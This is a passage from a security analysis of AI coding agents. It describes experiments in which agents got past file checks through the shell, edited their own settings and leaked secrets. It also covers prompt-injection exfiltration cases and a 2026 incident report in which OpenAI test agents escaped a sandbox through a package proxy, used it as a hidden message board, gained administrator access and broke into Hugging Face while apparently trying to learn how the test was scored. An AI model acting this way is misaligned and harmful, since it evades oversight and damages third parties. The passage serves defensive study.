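The first experiment tried to write a harmless file outside the workspace. The table shows what stood in the way in the scripted runs.

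| | Default and edits modes | Bypass mode, file tool | Bypass mode, shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approval prompt | Nothing | Nothing |
| Codex CLI | Kernel sandbox | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gemini CLI | Path check in the file tool | Path check in the file tool | Nothing |

The results for Claude Code and Codex CLI in bypass mode are unsurprising, since their users have asked the software not to stop the agent. Gemini CLI's bypass mode is more instructive because its file tool still blocks the write, but its shell carries it out. When a real model was in charge, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. These runs were apparently in bypass mode too, although this is not explicit in the paper. The task had asked for the file, so the model needed no bad intent to get past the check. Li and colleagues consider "degraded"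 the most dangerous of their verdicts because the system appears protected.

They sometimes describe this finding too broadly, for instance when they write that none of the path checks applies once the agent uses a shell. Their results support that claim only for bypass mode. In default and edits modes, Codex CLI's sandbox held, and OpenAI says it also covers shell commands.

The network experiment had a similar outcome. In scripted runs, a shell command could reach an internal host under all three agents. Claude Code and Gemini CLI also have a built-in tool for fetching web pages, and that tool did check the destination. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the host in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five, while Claude Code's never tried. All three used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools each product supplies. Codex CLI,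 for example, has no built-in fetch tool, so the model uses the shell.

The paper does not give the permission mode for the network runs. OpenAI describes Codex CLI's network access as off by default, so the Codex CLI result probably comes from bypass mode or from a configuration that had turned the network on. The result does not show that the default sandbox failed.

A third experiment tested whether an agent can change its own settings. In bypass mode, all three agents could write to their settings files, and Gemini CLI could also do so in edits mode, in five of five runs for each combination of agent and mode. This concerns Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof, because settings files can hold the permissions that are supposed to limit the agent. The experiment did not test whether the products then adopt the changes.

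### Stopping tasks and starting sub-agents

Complete mediation also matters after a process has started, because an operator may want to stop it. Li and colleagues asked each product to stop a background task in five scripted runs per product. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process. Gemini CLI could list its background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its identifiers referred to the shell that launched a command, not to the command itself. The paper does not link any of these results to a permission mode.

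A process that survives this way can keep writing files or sending data without further tool calls, so a gateway on the tool route cannot block it. An operator who stops an agent during an incident should therefore check which processes are still running, or shut down the whole container.

Agents can also start sub-agents to do part of their work. In all 45 runs, five for each combination of the three products and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. This is good for mediation in default and edits modes, because delegating a task did not get around the parent's limits. In bypass mode, the sub-agent was as unrestricted as its parent.

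OpenAI states that its sub-agents inherit the current sandbox policy, and Anthropic states that its sub-agents use the parent session's sandbox configuration. Inheritance keeps a sub-agent from exceeding its parent's authority, but it does not reduce that authority to what the smaller job needs, which the principle of least privilege would require.

Secrets can also pass from one process to another. Developers often keep keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. In the experiments, under all three products, a process could read the environment of another process belonging to the same user. When asked to read out such a secret, the model printed it in five of five runs in Codex CLI and four of five in Claude Code, but masked it every time in Gemini CLI. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's behaviour and found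 no mechanism behind it. Keeping provider keys at the gateway limits the damage only for keys that are not also on the developer's machine.

The products were less consistent about recording where a message comes from, which Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the system to establish in a foolproof way. When a sub-agent reports back, the software labels the report with its sender. Claude Code and Gemini CLI format the report so that its contents cannot be mistaken for such a label, but Codex CLI does not. All three also reload a saved session without checking who wrote its records. Li and colleagues have notified the vendors, and judge that none of these behaviours is an exploit in itself because each requires write access to the user's files.

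### What five runs can show

Each real-model result rests on five runs. If a behaviour occurs in all *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the underlying rate, is

*n* / (*n* + 1.96²)

For five runs this is 5 / 8.84, or about 0.57. A behaviour seen in all five runs could therefore occur as little as 57% of the time, and one seen in none of them could occur as much as 43% of the time. Gemini CLI accessed the network in one of five runs, which gives an interval of about 4% to 62%. These figures are too imprecise to rank the three products, and the researchers say that they do not compare which is more secure.

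Five runs are enough to show that a path is open, since one successful write proves that nothing blocked it, but they can't show that a path is closed. Claude Code's agent never tried to reach the internal host, but the scripted runs show that a shell command could have reached it.

The interval has little meaning for the scripted runs, because a script issues the same call each time and the software applies the same rules. Repeating these runs mainly guards against accidents in the test. The 45 sub-agent runs are better understood as nine configurations, each checked five times, than as 45 independent pieces of evidence. Repetition cannot show whether the results hold for other models, later versions, or interactive sessions in which a person answers the prompts.

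The experiments tested whether boundaries hold, not how often attacks succeed. An open path may cause little harm if models rarely take it. Two experiments changed a file while the agent was working on it. Most of the write tools would have overwritten that change without warning, yet the model preserved it in 99 of 99 valid real-model runs, usually by reading the file again. Results like this could be used to argue that process-level checks are unnecessary, but the protection came from the model's habits, which a different model or a prompt injection might change.

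Li and colleagues also list mistakes that initially gave them false results, which operators could easily repeat when testing their own controls. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the product had refused. In another test, two agents fetched a page with a tool that refuses internal hosts. No content arrived, so a search for leftover data found none and the test appeared to pass. A block counts as evidence only if the forbidden action actually reached the check.

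### Sandboxes that the operating system enforces

Codex CLI's default sandbox comes closest to the check on a process described above. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits apply to every command Codex starts, so version-control tools, package managers and test runners inherit them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the defaults confine writes to the workspace and turn off network access for commands. Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including the one that holds Codex's configuration. On Linux, the sandbox uses bubblewrap, a program that restricts a process's view of the system, and a kernel filter that restricts the requests a process may make. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system.

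OpenAI treats the sandbox and the approval prompts as separate controls. A user can turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox, so an agent can run unattended and still be confined. The full-access setting removes the limits on files and network, so an agent running with that setting and no prompts has no boundary left.

Claude Code has a comparable sandbox, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. When turned on, it covers shell commands and any scripts, programs or subprocesses they spawn, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code's permission rules, which are applied to the text of a command before it runs. With the sandbox, the operating system limits the running process, so the limits hold even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. The sandbox also blocks writes to Claude Code's settings files, and rules that widen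 write access can't override this.

The sandbox confines the shell but not the other tools, which is the reverse of the per-tool gap. Claude Code's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a developer uses a sandbox setting to stop commands from reading a folder, the built-in file tool may still read it. The University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing* warns its users that a control on either commands or the file tool does not automatically cover the other.

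Users can also make exceptions. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry in the manual and edits modes, but in bypass mode it runs without a prompt. Administrators can disable these retries. The exceptions exist because some ordinary tools, such as Docker and most database clients, do not work inside the sandbox. A developer who needs these tools every day has a strong incentive to exempt them, and an exempted command runs with the developer's full access.

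Gemini CLI users can turn on a sandbox with a command flag, an environment variable or a setting, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. The default macOS profile confines writes to the project folder but allows broad reading and network access, so it would address the file-write result above but not the network result. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, describes Gemini CLI's sandbox as lighter than Codex CLI's because it relies more on programs the operating system provides. Codex CLI has more isolation code of its own, so reviewers have more to check.

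For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends going beyond a sandbox around shell commands and enclosing the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime, a research preview, applies the same operating-system limits as the shell sandbox to the entire program. With any of these, file tools, MCP servers and sub-agents share one boundary. KAIROS, the research design that moves the monitor to the edge of a virtual machine, also encloses the whole agent in one boundary.

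Even then, the timing of a check matters. On macOS, the runtime checks its list of protected files whenever a program tries to write. On Linux, it builds the list once, at launch, so the list does not cover files or repositories the session creates later. This is another example of the remembered checks that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Anthropic advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session has created.

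Li and colleagues rate sandboxes around the whole agent as meeting all three of Anderson's requirements. They also rate checks that intercept tool calls as impossible to bypass, which seems to conflict with their own experiments. They explain that the rating applies to a mechanism on the path it covers, and that a deployed check must also cover every path.

### What the kernel cannot judge

Their main reservation about sandboxes is that a boundary around the agent adds no protection inside that boundary. The user's request, a downloaded web page and a tool's output all reach the same model, and any of them can lead to an action with the agent's full authority. The kernel applies the same limits to that action whether the user or the web page prompted it.

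The kernel also has no information about what an action is for. If the finance agent's workspace contains the unreleased results, the sandbox lets every program the agent starts read them. It would treat a script that prepares the board's report the same as one that copies the figures into a public document, as long as both write inside the workspace. OpenAI says that actions inside the sandbox go ahead without extra review, even when the user has turned on automatic reviews of approval requests.

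Actions on other computers are even harder for the kernel to check. When an agent sends an email through a remote service, the local kernel handles only a connection to that service. The recipient and the text are encrypted, so only the gateway on the tool route or the service itself can apply a rule about who may receive the results. The gateway, however, can't inspect the programs that a shell command starts.

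By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read the entire computer except for certain denied folders, and Anthropic notes that this includes files with credentials. The product has no built-in list of credentials to deny, so users have to list the files they want to protect. Otherwise, network limits have to keep the data from leaving. Claude Code's network proxy allows or blocks connections based on the host name a program requests, and it normally does not inspect encrypted contents. A user who approves a large site such as GitHub therefore allows programs to send any data there. Anthropic warns that any sandbox that allows outbound connections can still leak data the agent can read.

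## Can information leave through channels the gateway does not inspect?

The finance agent has to read the unreleased results to prepare the board's report, so blocking its access to the file would stop that work. Once the agent has read the figures, the company needs to control where they go. Checks on individual calls are enough only if they cover every channel the figures could travel through, including those that nobody designed for communication.

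### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs another person's program, called the service, on private data. Operating systems of the time could already stop the service from accessing data the customer had not granted it, but the service could still pass the granted data to its owner. Such a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a wrong answer, which gives the customer evidence for a complaint.

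The service might store the data until the service's owner next calls it, or write it to a file the owner can read. It might encode the data in its bill, which the owner has to see. It might also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program can read the data from the machine's performance. Lampson sorted these leaks into storage channels (files and other state that one program writes and another reads), legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not intended to transfer information. Here, "side channel" means any path that carries information but was not meant for communication.

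Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but it is impractical because even a request to the operating system can carry information. Lampson proposed a weaker rule that every program a confined program calls must be confined or trusted not to leak. The confined program must also retain no memory between calls. The customer has to determine what the program can put into the bill and the covert channels, for example by calculating the bill from published prices. Enforcing this for system load may require deliberately slowing the program down. A less demanding option, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to limit how much information a channel can carry.

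Agents break several of these rules by design. Many keep a long-term memory, and many call outside tools that the company neither confines nor trusts. Their legitimate channels are emails and web requests, which can carry far more information than a bill. Storage channels also remain a problem. In 2026, OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a package service they shared. In 1973 the suspect was the service's owner, but with an agent it is usually an outsider who has planted instructions in something the agent reads.

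Lampson doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. This seriously limits a gateway, because it can inspect only the channels its designers thought of.

### Permitted calls that add up to a leak

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls access control a gate because it only determines whether an agent may have a resource. In an example from Google Cloud, two reasonable permissions together allow a leak. Jordan authorises an agent to read and send email, and asks it to read new messages each morning and process what it can. A message from Sasha contains instructions to forward all of Jordan's incoming mail to an outside address. Ordinary permissions allow the whole sequence because each step uses access that Jordan granted.

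Google's policy engine is meant to stop this, but Jordan's request is so broad that the engine might accept forwarding mail as "processing" it. A written rule about recipients would give the engine a more definite standard to apply. Neither the engine nor such a rule covers information that leaves without a tool call.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

The same problem appears in all eleven attacks analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. The paper finds that every attack violates secure information flow, the principle that sensitive information must not reach untrusted places, even through side channels. It also checks each attack against least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance (attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base) and allowance for human weakness (the design allows for people misreading prompts and misconfiguring rules). The table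 lists the violations of these four principles.

| Attack | What was at risk | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Emails and other private data | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | The agent's whole file system | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Secrets in the agent's environment | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | All later conversations | Tamper resistance |
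| Amp | Control of the developer's machine | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | The user's account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | The user's terminal and clipboard | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details on a logged-in site | Human weakness |
| Cursor | Project secrets and cloud credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Keys on the developer's machine | Least privilege |
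| AI ClickFix | Control of the agent's computer | Least privilege, human weakness |

The paper's table lists eleven cases under information flow, six under least privilege, three under complete mediation, and two each under tamper resistance and human weakness. The text does not always match the table. It also lists the ChatGPT memory case under least privilege, because the app could contact any server whether or not the user's request called for it, and the Cursor case under complete mediation and tamper resistance. Counting those would raise least privilege to seven, complete mediation to four and tamper resistance to three. The Cursor attack also worked only if a developer had switched off approvals, but neither the table nor the text lists it under human weakness.

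The perfect score for information flow is less striking because the paper applies that principle to untrusted instructions coming in as well as secrets going out, and all eleven attacks began with planted instructions. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-wrote *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, an earlier treatment of the same cases. The totals therefore can't show how common each kind of failure is among agents in general.

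The low count for complete mediation is more useful for judging gateways, because it means the paper does not attribute most of these attacks to requests that escaped checking. A gateway could have received every request and still let the information out, because the policy allowed each step.

### How ChatGPT's memory became a leak

ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about a user and supplies them to later conversations. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a 2024 post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, showed that an untrusted web page or document could plant an instruction in that memory. The macOS app would then keep sending the user's conversations to an outside server, in new chats as well as the current one. An agent with memory can therefore keep leaking information long after the harmful page is gone, which is why Lampson wanted confined programs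 to have no memory.

Rehberger had already reported the outbound path in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on web addresses, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. Each app had to run the check itself, and the iPhone app did not. Neither did the macOS and Android apps that OpenAI released the following year. This looks like incomplete mediation too, although the paper's analysis does not list it. A check on OpenAI's servers would not have depended on each new app including it.

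In May 2024, Rehberger reported that outsiders could plant memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. A demonstration of the full leak followed in June. In September, OpenAI closed the outbound path in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, but according to Embrace The Red, a web page could still plant memories.

OpenAI has since changed how it decides which addresses an agent may open. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain data as well as a destination, so requesting it can disclose that data. A list of trusted sites is an incomplete defence because some trusted sites forward requests elsewhere, and frequent warnings teach users to click through them. OpenAI instead keeps an index of addresses that a crawler with no access to users' conversations has found on the public web. The agent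 may fetch an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning.

This method controls information flow without tracking it. An address that was public independently of the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's secrets, however the model came to request it. The guarantee is narrow, and OpenAI notes that it does not make a page's content trustworthy. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most attempts to extract conversation data fail earlier because the model refuses. When the model complies, the system either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

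OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a stricter option, arrived in June 2026. It limits outbound requests to stop a prompt injection from completing the last stage of a leak, according to OpenAI's description (quoted in Willison, 2026). Injected text can still distort the model's answers. Like Lampson's isolation rule, Lockdown Mode gains safety by making the program less useful.

### A command that needed no approval

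Claude Code normally asks the developer before it runs a shell command, but it doesn't ask about commands on a list it treats as safe. *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes a 2025 flaw to an overly broad list. Someone who could get untrusted text into the agent's context could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without the developer's confirmation.

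The approval check worked as designed here, since the command was on the approved list. Whoever wrote the list had apparently considered only the command's ordinary purpose and overlooked that running it could also send information out. The paper on the eleven attacks describes this as a violation of least privilege, because an agent does not need every shell command with unrestricted arguments at all times.

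Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 May 2025 and proposed requiring approval for the commands involved. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* records that Anthropic rated it high severity and reported a fix on 6 June, in version 1.0.4. Anthropic later forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update. Claude Code's optional sandbox now also limits outbound traffic, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Anthropic has had to patch those limits.

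Isolation from the network can fail in a similar way. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a side channel to the public internet from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI closed it on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. A rule about email recipients could not have blocked this channel, because it did not use email.

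### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is a more general answer. It labels data at its source, carries the label along as programs process the data, and checks the label before anything leaves. The finance agent needs only two labels, "public" and "unreleased". In the usual notation, public ⊑ unreleased means that "unreleased" is at least as restrictive as "public".

When a program combines data, the result takes the join of the labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that covers all the inputs. Purdue University lecture notes present this rule as part of the lattice model, the standard mathematical framework for such labels. With two inputs, *a* and *b*, it reads:

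label(output) = label(*a*) ⊔ label(*b*)

A summary that draws on the results file and a published press release is therefore unreleased. Each recipient also has a clearance. Addresses at example.com are cleared for unreleased material, and everyone else only for public material. The monitor permits a message if

label(content) ⊑ clearance(recipient)

Suppose the agent reads the results, writes a two-line summary and proposes to email it to an outside investor. The monitor blocks the email because the content is unreleased and the investor is cleared only for public information. It would allow the agent to email the same summary to the company's controller. The summary keeps its label when the agent rewords or translates it, so paraphrasing doesn't remove the restriction, as it might with a keyword filter. The formal monitor described earlier recorded in its state what the agent had read,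 and label rules are a systematic way to update that record.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) builds this comparison into FlowSeal, which intercepts outgoing calls in ordinary code, so the check still runs if an attacker has misled the model. For recipients it cannot classify, FlowSeal uses a separate decision step that returns only "safe" or "blocked". It leaves out the reason because an explanation could reveal something about the protected records. Google's engine, by contrast, returns a readable reason so that the agent can explain the refusal to the user.

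Labels also have to apply to actions that depend on labelled data. If the agent invites an outside adviser to an urgent meeting only when profits have fallen, the invitation reveals something about the results even if it contains no figures. *SPA* (2026) checks the agent's plan and gives each step the labels of any data that determined whether the step would run. The invitation would then count as unreleased. SPA uses a second set of labels for trustworthiness, and each output gets the label of its least trustworthy input, so an outsider's text does not become more trusted when a model rewrites it.

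All of this adds to what the company has to trust. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the labels and the software that propagates and enforces them belong to the trusted computing base.

### Why labels spread to everything

In an ordinary program, a tool can track which variables contribute to a result. If a program calculates next year's budget from unreleased results and separately formats a lunch menu, only the budget is labeled unreleased. A language model receives everything in one stream of text, and any part of it may influence any word of the reply. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which inputs influenced an output, so the safe assumption is that every output carries the labels of every input.

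After the finance agent has read the results, everything it writes in that session is therefore labeled unreleased, including a note to an outside caterer about lunch. If the agent saves something to memory, the next session that loads that memory starts restricted, and any sub-agent that receives its messages becomes restricted too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, and other researchers call it label creep. Eventually almost everything has the strictest label, and the labels no longer help separate safe actions from dangerous ones.

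Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a better arrangement of agents could limit the spread. They measured the loss of usefulness as

loss = restricted tool calls / all tool calls

where a restricted call is one that brings in sensitive data or that an already restricted agent makes. For example, if a single agent makes 20 calls and reads the results on the third, 18 of the 20 are restricted and the loss is 90%. If the agent leaves that read until the fifteenth call, the loss is 30%.

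The simulations divided randomly generated tasks, mostly of 20 interdependent tool calls, among several agents. Gregory and colleagues compared layouts such as a star, in which messages pass through a central agent, and a mesh, in which every agent can contact every other one directly. They also calculated an ideal layout for each task, with only the direct links the task needed. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the mesh matched the ideal, while the star's loss was about 5 percentage points higher. The star's loss is higher because its central agent picks up the labels of messages meant for other agents. The common arrangement of a main agent with several sub-agents resembles a star.

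Layouts with more direct links lost less. The rank correlation between loss and the share of possible links present was −0.96, based on only nine layouts, but the mechanism is plausible. Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each one keeps a separate context, but it creates more communication to monitor. A mesh has 10 links with 5 agents and 190 with 20. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents lowered the loss in every layout without requiring more links, so it is probably the easiest of these measures for a company to adopt.

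Some loss remained even in the ideal layout, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot solve the problem. Their simulation contained no language model and counted every restricted call as a loss, although a policy might allow many of them. For instance, the finance agent's restricted email to its own controller would go through. The results are better evidence of which layouts spread labels than of how much work a real company would lose.

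### Keeping labels narrow

One remedy is to keep sensitive or untrusted content away from the model that plans the work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes this approach, called the Dual LLM pattern, which the research systems CaMeL and FIDES implement. The planning model works with a placeholder for a document, while a second, quarantined model reads the document. In SPA, the quarantined model has no tools, and its output inherits the labels of whatever it read. The finance agent's planner could have a summary sent to the controller without seeing the figures, and its later note to the caterer would still be labeled public.

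A planner that cannot read a document can't change its plan based on the document's contents, which an agent must do if it is supposed to follow the instructions in a software manual. The original pattern let the planner see restricted outputs from the quarantined model. This resembles Lampson's suggestion of limiting a channel's capacity when closing it would be impractical.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and give the output only those inputs' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three lines of research, which it presents as open problems: labels that record how much information an output carries about each source, experiments that remove or alter an input and measure the effect on the agent's actions, and analysis of the model's internal workings.

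*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to follow information by its meaning. On TaintBench, a benchmark from the same paper, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows from a source to an outgoing action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. FIDES scored 54.0% and 50.5%. The two systems performed about equally on two older benchmarks that do not specifically label information flows. TaintBench tests the task NeuroTaint was built for, so the large gap probably overstates NeuroTaint's general advantage.

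Missing 6.5% of flows would be a good result for an investigative tool, but it is a weakness in a barrier. The misses mostly involved information that was reworded or passed between sessions, and an attacker might deliberately exploit those cases. The conservative rule that labels everything has no such misses among the flows it tracks. A company that adopts semantic tracking gets more work out of its agents but loses that assurance.

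Vendors can also apply a much coarser rule to a whole session. In an example from Google Cloud, the rule blocks the agent from loading skills that can send messages once the conversation contains untrusted content, such as scraped web pages. This doesn't require tracking individual facts, but it also stops an agent that has read one web page from loading the skill it needs to send a harmless email.

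### Releasing information on purpose

Any system in which labels only accumulate needs a way to remove them. Declassification is a controlled exception that permits a specified release of sensitive information, such as when the finance agent's figures have to become public on the morning of the earnings release. Endorsement is the corresponding exception for untrusted data. It lets the agent treat selected data as trusted for a defined purpose, such as following one supplier's technical documentation.

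Something other than the model sending the data has to decide when to remove a label, or the label would protect very little. In *SafeFlow* (2026), labels persist until an outgoing action meets an explicit release rule. A model may point to evidence, but its explanation can't clear a label. For the earnings release, a suitable rule might depend on the publication time and the finance director's approval.

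Many exceptions are harder to write down in advance, and asking a person each time brings back the approval prompts that companies adopted agents to avoid. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reduces these requests by having the agent consider labels when it plans, so it can choose steps that need no exception. Signed documents could settle some of the remaining cases, such as a code change from a known maintainer. But a signature establishes only who wrote the change, so the company still has to decide what that person's text may cause the agent to do.

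## How did a package proxy fail as a barrier at OpenAI in 2026?

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment without direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They escaped through an internal service for downloading software, which OpenAI had installed so that its sandboxes would not need the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the design and the sequence of events in enough detail to match each failure to a protection principle.

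### A sandbox with one permitted path

OpenAI's research environment gave each run of an agent its own container, with a shell, a Python interpreter and tools for installing software. Separate network rules determined what the container could reach. Many tasks need packages, ready-made software that programmers normally download from public registries. To keep containers from contacting those registries directly, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. When a container requested a package, the service fetched it from outside and kept a copy. Some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

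Like an agent gateway, the package service was the approved intermediary between the agent and the outside world. But its job was to distribute software, and OpenAI had not built it to contain a hostile user.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and use security flaws. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the tasks without the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so the agents apparently looked for other routes in large part because they were stuck.

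### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The table gives the main dates, as OpenAI reconstructed them.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the package service during training | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access around this time |
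| 26–27 June | Became administrators of the service and scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the evaluation continued |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, withdrew a shared credential from new workloads and resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response; Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself |
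| 19–21 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | Stopped the evaluation after an alert, linked the two incidents and announced its involvement |

Agents began leaving notes because of broken training tasks. In early May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which required files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file there. A few days later, another agent left a note asking for a missing file, and other agents found the note. The research model that later drove the attack trained while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, increased during one of the training runs behind that model. A gap in a training environment can therefore affect more than the run in which it occurs,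 because training may reward agents for using it.

The alert of 27 June was OpenAI's clearest chance to intervene. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. When the service failed a week later, a new investigation found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, but the leaders in charge of the response did not understand why the message board mattered. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

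Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. The monitoring tool had worked, but an alarm leaves the decision to a person who may not recognise what the alarm means, while a reference monitor refuses an action before it happens.

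### How far the damage went

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system. They also misused an account on another company's storage platform and an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

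Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. The company reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its published software was clean. It was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. The disclosure also describes how guardrails unexpectedly hindered the company's analysis of the attack. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own machines.

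Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

Two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, examined how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check their method.

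Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, worked from data the company supplied and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors. Their investigation did not cover the extent of the compromise, the safeguards or the remedies, so the damage figures depend on what OpenAI and Hugging Face reported about their own systems.

### An indirect route to the internet

On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package service, which had its own internet access for fetching packages. Flaws in the service let agents make it send requests to other destinations.

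This is a failure of complete mediation. The network rule checked which machine was opening a connection, and the package service was allowed to open one. Nothing effectively checked whether the request was for a package or which agent had sent it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same diagnosis. The service met neither Anderson's standard for programs exempt from the monitor's check nor Lampson's standard for programs that a confined program calls.

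A second check at the point where the service connected to the internet, allowing connections only to approved registries, would have covered the indirect route too. OpenAI could also have filled the service with packages in advance and given it no internet access. Agents could then still have used a flaw to take over the service, but that would not have put them online. This setup would have been less convenient, because someone would have had to decide beforehand which packages agents would need.

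### One credential for many workloads

By design, many research workloads shared one credential for the package service. They needed it to install software, but it also let them write to the service. The agents built their first message board using only this credential. In June they combined it with a flaw in the service to become administrators.

Under least privilege, each run would have had its own credential, valid only for reading packages and only until the run ended. Separate credentials would also have made it easier to trace a request to a run. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead says the violation was that access meant for retrieving packages became access to the whole internet. The two diagnoses are compatible, since the permission was too broad both in what it allowed inside the service and in what it made reachable outside.

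In early July, OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads, but this did not end the messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent rebuilt the board with requests that carried no credential. The service violated the principle of fail-safe defaults because it accepted requests from callers that nobody had authorized.

At Hugging Face, a narrow permission limited what one agent could reach. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, obtained a temporary credential that belonged to a single production machine. The agent could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for broader listings and for stored secrets. Other agents found more powerful credentials, so this limit did not stop the attack as a whole.

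### A store that separate runs could write to

OpenAI meant to isolate the runs from one another and gave each its own container, but they all used the same package service, Artifactory, which stored what they put there. This kind of sharing goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism. Wijk and colleagues note that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. Agents could notice other agents downloading packages before any of them had deliberately sent a message.

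In Lampson's terms, the service was a storage channel, and its use as a message board violated secure information flow. It carried information between simultaneous runs. On 10 July, for example, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the public internet, and it posted them for the others. It also carried information from earlier runs to later ones. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. Starting each run in a fresh container doesn't remove what previous runs left in a shared store.

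A simple calculation shows why the sharing mattered so much. Suppose an attack needs *k* separate discoveries and each agent has a probability *p* of making any one of them. If *N* agents work in isolation, one of them has to make every discovery itself:

P(isolated) = 1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)ᴺ

If they share what they find, it is enough for each discovery to be made by somebody:

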